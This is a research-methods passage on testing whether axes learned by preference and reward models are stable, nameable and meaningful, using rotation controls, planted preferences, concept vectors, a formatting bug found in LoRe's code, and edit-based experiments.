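When the true factors are unknown, researchers often compare fits that differ only in their random starting point, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. This is a useful check on the optimization but weak evidence that the axes are meaningful. For example, repeated fits to the same data give the same principal components, whether or not those components match anything people care about.

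A better test is to fit the preference model to two separate groups of users, then to two sets of prompts, and then to responses from two language models. Each change removes one explanation for why the axes agree. For instance, if the axes stay the same when the users change but not when the language model changes, they probably depend on how the first language model writes.

Some disagreement can also come from the rotation algorithm. Varimax searches for the best rotation and can stop at one that is only locally best. *Varimax rotation based on gradient projection* (2018) reports that one common algorithm needs between 10 and more than 500 random starts to perform at its best. A developer who uses a single start could conclude that the axes are unstable when the searches only stopped at different local optima.

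Rotating one solution onto another before comparing them tests whether they span the same space, not whether their axes are stable. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) used text embeddings to map survey items about human values, rotated the map to fit one based on human judgements, and found congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 for the two dimensions. This is fair evidence that the text contains roughly the same plane, but the axes match because the researchers chose the rotation that made them match. Personality psychologists do this deliberately. *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* recommends rotating new data towards an established target to see whether the familiar five factors can be found in it. This makes sense when a field has already agreed on its axes, which nobody has done for learned preference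 functions.

### Naming rotated axes

Language models can name almost any axis, so a plausible name proves little until someone has checked how plausible the names of arbitrary axes would be. A control for this is cheap:

1. Scale the learned functions to equal variance and mix them with a random rotation. Repeat this for perhaps 20 rotations.
2. Show the labeller the responses at the two ends of every axis, learned and rotated, in random order and with the same instructions.
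3. Give each name to a second judge who has not seen the axis. For new pairs of responses, the judge uses the name alone to predict which response scores higher.
4. Compare the judge's accuracy for the learned axes with that for the rotated ones.

The third step uses randomly chosen pairs because extreme responses make almost any name seem to fit. Suppose there are eight uncorrelated criteria with Gaussian scores. A random axis will have a correlation of 0.65, on average, with its closest criterion. If that criterion is formality, about 96% of the responses two standard deviations up the axis will be more formal than average, and "formality" will seem an obvious name. But on randomly chosen pairs, a perfect judge of formality would predict which response scores higher on the axis only a little over 70% of the time, compared with 100% for a pure formality axis.

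The control is less informative with only two functions, because a random axis in the plane is on average 22.5 degrees from the nearer criterion, and the same judge would be correct about 88% of the time.

If the names of rotated axes predict as well as the names of the learned axes, the names are evidence that the subspace contains nameable directions, but not that the learned axes are special. The rotations have to stay inside the learned subspace. Luo and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues compared their axes with random directions in the whole embedding, which tests whether the subspace is useful, not whether its particular axes are special. GPT-4 named the components that Shenfeld and colleagues learned, and it would take an afternoon to rotate those six or eight functions and ask GPT-4 to name the results.

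### Reward Basis Decomposition

The method of Eldagla and colleagues, Reward Basis Decomposition, is a good case for applying these tests because it was designed around the non-uniqueness. It starts from a frozen reward model that turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The basis reward functions are directions in that embedding, stored as the columns of a matrix $V$. Each user's weights are the sum of a population part and a personal part,

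$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u,$$

and training maximizes the likelihood of the choices minus the penalty

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^N\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2.$$

Weights can take either sign. Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the population direction $V\bar w$ and each user's whole direction $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$, not the columns of $V$, because mixing changes neither $V\bar w$ nor $V\delta_u$. When separate axes are needed, they recommend computing $V\delta_u$ for all users, centring these vectors, taking their principal axes by singular value decomposition, and applying varimax.

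Applying varimax to the personal parts is sensible because the resulting axes depend on how users differ, not on the arbitrary basis in which training stopped. But the axes still need all the tests above, because varimax will return axes even if the personal parts are noise.

### Preferences planted in synthetic users

A method that finds no individual differences might be unable to detect them, so the researchers first tried it on synthetic data with known differences. Each of the 60 simulated users, or personas, liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others, and together they judged 14,400 pairs of responses. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two personas preferred different responses.

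| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Signed weights, one function | 0.890 |
| Nonnegative weights (LoRe), one function | 0.509 |
| Nonnegative weights (LoRe), two functions | 0.888 |

With one reward function and simplex weights, LoRe assigned everyone the same reward, so it could do no better than chance. A second function let it represent the opposite preference.

Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction predicted held-out choices 40 percentage points better than that of another user chosen at random. But the method matched only about half of the users to their own true direction, and LoRe matched 16 percentage points fewer on average.

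The two results are compatible because one signed function was nearly enough to predict the choices. Knowing which side of the main disagreement a user is on is enough for most of the accuracy, but it gives little detail. This control therefore shows that the method can detect differences between people, but it is a weaker test of whether the method can recover several separate axes.

The researchers also planted preferences in PRISM's real embeddings. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and made one group of users favour it and another group oppose it. Held-out accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83 when the planted signal was half the size of a typical difference between responses. When they made the signal eight times stronger, accuracy stayed at 0.83 but their measure of alignment between the learned subspace and the planted direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so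 accuracy did not show how well the model had recovered that direction.

### No measurable personal part in real comparisons

The change of −0.0007 in accuracy when the researchers removed the personal parts on Community Alignment had a standard deviation of 0.0019. They checked several explanations for the lack of a difference:

- The penalty might have suppressed the personal parts. Removing it completely gave a difference of −0.0012, again within the noise.
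- Users might have answered too few questions. Restricting the analysis to those with at least 200 comparisons, or at least 250, made no difference.
- The shared functions might have been competing with the personal parts during training. The researchers froze them and fitted only $\delta_u$ for 60 new users. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points below that of the population direction after 5 comparisons and 0.5 points below it after 50.

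On PRISM, a user's own direction was no better than another user's. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user, so this result is less informative.

There are no personal axes to label for these data and this model, but individual preferences may still exist. Eldagla and colleagues used one pretrained reward model and two data sets, and kept only English comparisons from Community Alignment, which probably removed some of the variation between its five countries. The embedding may also hide individual preferences, because it comes from a model trained to produce the same scores for everyone, and such a model might discard features on which people disagree. Planting a signal in the embeddings can't test for this, because it adds the signal after the model would have discarded those features.

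### The same scores from different vectors

The population direction predicts choices. On Community Alignment, it outperformed the pretrained reward model by about three percentage points, even for users who were not in its training data. The table shows how well this direction replicated.

| What changed between fits | Cosine between population directions |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 1,500 training steps | 0.82 |
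| Random seed, 10,000 training steps | 0.9999 |
| Division into training and test data | 0.86 |
| Users (two halves with no overlap) | 0.37 |

The first two rows show how unfinished training can look like a failure of identifiability. After 1,500 steps, the ten fits seemed to be several distinct solutions, even though their accuracy was already within 0.2 percentage points of its final value. With longer training, all ten converged to the same solution.

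The figure of 0.86 overstates the axis's stability, because different splits of one data set share much of their training data. Training on separate halves of the users is a fairer test, and the cosine between the two resulting directions was only 0.37. But their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices equally well, to within 0.2 percentage points.

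Two directions can have a low cosine and still give highly correlated scores because some parts of an embedding hardly vary between responses. For example, the directions (1, 1.3, 0) and (1, 0, 1.3) have a cosine of 0.37, but if the second and third coordinates each have a twentieth of the variance of the first, the scores have a correlation of 0.92. The choices provide little information about coordinates that hardly vary, so separate fits give them different weights. Comparing scores, as in the matrices $A$ and $B$, avoids this problem.

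Eldagla and colleagues describe the population direction as nearly perpendicular to that of the pretrained reward model, with cosines of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment. But the scores from the two directions have correlations of 0.63 and 0.75, so they rank responses much more similarly than the cosines suggest. The population direction is more accurate, so it isn't a copy of the reward model's.

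Users' whole directions had a cosine of 0.86 across splits of the data, matching the population direction's cosine to four decimal places. They were stable because they consisted almost entirely of the population direction, so their stability doesn't show that the model learned stable individual tastes. The only way to notice this is to test the personal parts separately.

### Concept vectors that depend on who wrote the text

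To find out what the population direction rewards, the researchers compared it with vectors for eleven named concepts. Each vector is the average difference between the embeddings of paired responses, which a language model wrote to differ on that concept. The population direction was significantly closer to seven of the concepts than random directions were, with absolute cosines between 0.04 and 0.08.

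Passing that threshold doesn't mean much, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with any given vector, so even tiny overlaps are statistically significant. The seven findings also aren't independent, since the vectors for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98 with each other, and by one measure the eleven vectors span only about 3.5 dimensions.

A more serious problem appeared when a second language model wrote text for six of the concepts from identical prompts.

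| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The mean cosine between the two models' vectors is 0.667, or 0.85 excluding repetition. Sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement, because vectors from two halves of the same model's text had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. Both models had written correct examples of repetition, but their vectors for it were about 104 degrees apart.

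Differences of this size can overwhelm the alignments the researchers wanted to measure. The second "fluency" vector has 0.63 of its length perpendicular to the first, so switching to it could turn an alignment of 0.06 into a much larger one or reverse its sign. The concepts kept the same ranking when the writer changed, but the alignment with diversity was no longer significant. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging each vector over several writers, or at least naming the writer used.

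In a control that deserves wider use, they reversed each choice with probability one half and refitted the model. The new direction was unrelated to the old one, predicted choices no better than chance, and did not align with any concept. The original direction's alignments therefore came from people's choices and not just from the texts. The principal components of Luo and colleagues would fail this test, because they stay essentially the same when choices are reversed at random.

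### A stable axis that detected brackets

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in LoRe's released code. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, so every rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could get nearly every comparison right by detecting the brackets, even in the held-out data, which contained the same error. When both responses were formatted the same way, LoRe was only about as accurate as the pretrained reward model.

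The researchers also fixed code that was meant to keep the basis close to the pretrained model's reward direction but had loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer. They dropped 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because those turns had no rejected response.

Before the correction, every basis function had converged on the direction that detected brackets. That axis would have passed all the stability tests because it would have reappeared with new seeds, new users and new prompts, and it predicted held-out choices almost perfectly. Finding the problem required checking what the axis measured.

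A learned axis might also reflect response length. The researchers checked this by predicting that people prefer the longer response, which was right for 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs by word count and 49.6% by character count. These near-chance results suggest that length doesn't explain the population direction, but they don't rule it out for a personal axis. Half the users might like long responses and half short ones, and their preferences would cancel out in the total. The developer should therefore also check how strongly the axis's own scores correlate with length.

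### Editing responses

Correlations with length or formatting can't settle what an axis measures, because real responses differ in many ways at once. Edits can. Let $y^{+j}$ be the response $y$ rewritten to have more of attribute $j$ and otherwise left alone. The average effect of the edit on axis $k$ is

$$E_{jk} = \frac{1}{s_k}\,\mathrm{mean}\big[\phi_k(x,y^{+j}) - \phi_k(x,y)\big],$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the axis's scores among responses to the same prompt. An axis deserves the name "formality" if edits to formality move it a lot and other edits hardly move it.

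The table gives invented effects for three axes. If formal responses in the data also tend to be longer or shorter, a labeller could easily call any of the three axes "formality".

| Edit | Formality | Formality and conciseness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| More formal, same length | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Shorter, equally formal | 0 | 0.53 | −1.0 |

The second row of effects matters most because a developer who tested only the edit that matches the label would accept both the mixed axis and the pure one.

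People who don't know the purpose of the edits should check that each one changed the intended attribute and nothing else they can see. Several language models or people should write the edits, given what happened to repetition. Including paraphrases that change none of the attributes also helps, because if scores on an axis shift just as much for those, the axis is responding to rewriting itself.

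### Predicting new choices

Edits show what a function measures on a set of texts, but not whether people choose by it. Suppose formal responses in the training data also tended to be more accurate, and the model has no function for accuracy. A user who cares only about accuracy will then get a large weight on formality, even if the formality function measures nothing but formality.

We can test whether axis $k$ deserves the label "formality" by collecting new choices between responses edited to differ only in formality. If the label is right, user $u$'s reward gap between two such responses should be $w_{u,k}$ times their gap in formality. Users with high weights on this axis should then choose the formal version more often than users with low weights, whatever their weights on the other axes. A user who cares only about accuracy should choose at random.

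If one weight is enough to predict the user's choice, that supports the label, because the prediction would need several weights in a rotated basis. Predicting the choice from the user's total reward does not test the axis, since the total is the same in every basis.

Such a study can be fairly small. If users with high weights choose the formal version 60% of the time and users with low weights choose it 40% of the time, about 95 independent answers from each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The developer should fix the label, the edits and the two groups before collecting the answers.

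A third kind of test uses the axis to change the system's output. The developer generates many candidate responses, picks those that score highest on the axis, and asks people who don't know the axis's name to describe how these responses differ from ordinary ones. This test is the closest to what a slider for the axis would do. It can also expose errors that appear only at extreme scores, where the function may have had no training examples.

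Stable factors can still fail to match behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used congruence coefficients to check whether the factors in language models' questionnaire answers replicated across two halves of the data. It also found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

### What each result permits a developer to claim

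| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The model predicts held-out choices | It predicts similar users' choices between similar responses |
| Personal weights improve those predictions | The data contain individual differences that the model can use |
| Principal angles are small between fits to different users and prompts | The subspace is reproducible |
| Matched scores are far above those of randomly rotated axes | This method reproducibly finds these axes |
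| Names predict scores better for learned axes than for rotated ones | The names fit these axes better than they would fit arbitrary mixtures |
| Only the matching edits move an axis | The function measures the named attribute on responses like these |
| One weight predicts choices between edited responses | People differ in how much they value that attribute |

Which rows are needed depends on how the axis will be used. An auditor who wants to know whether one deployed reward model favours flattery can skip to the edits, and the result will hold for that model even if another training run would have produced different axes. A company that wants to offer users a formality slider needs the last two rows, and will need to repeat those tests after retraining unless the axes have also proved reproducible. A researcher who claims to have discovered the dimensions of human preference needs every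 row, with data from more than one population and more than one source of responses.
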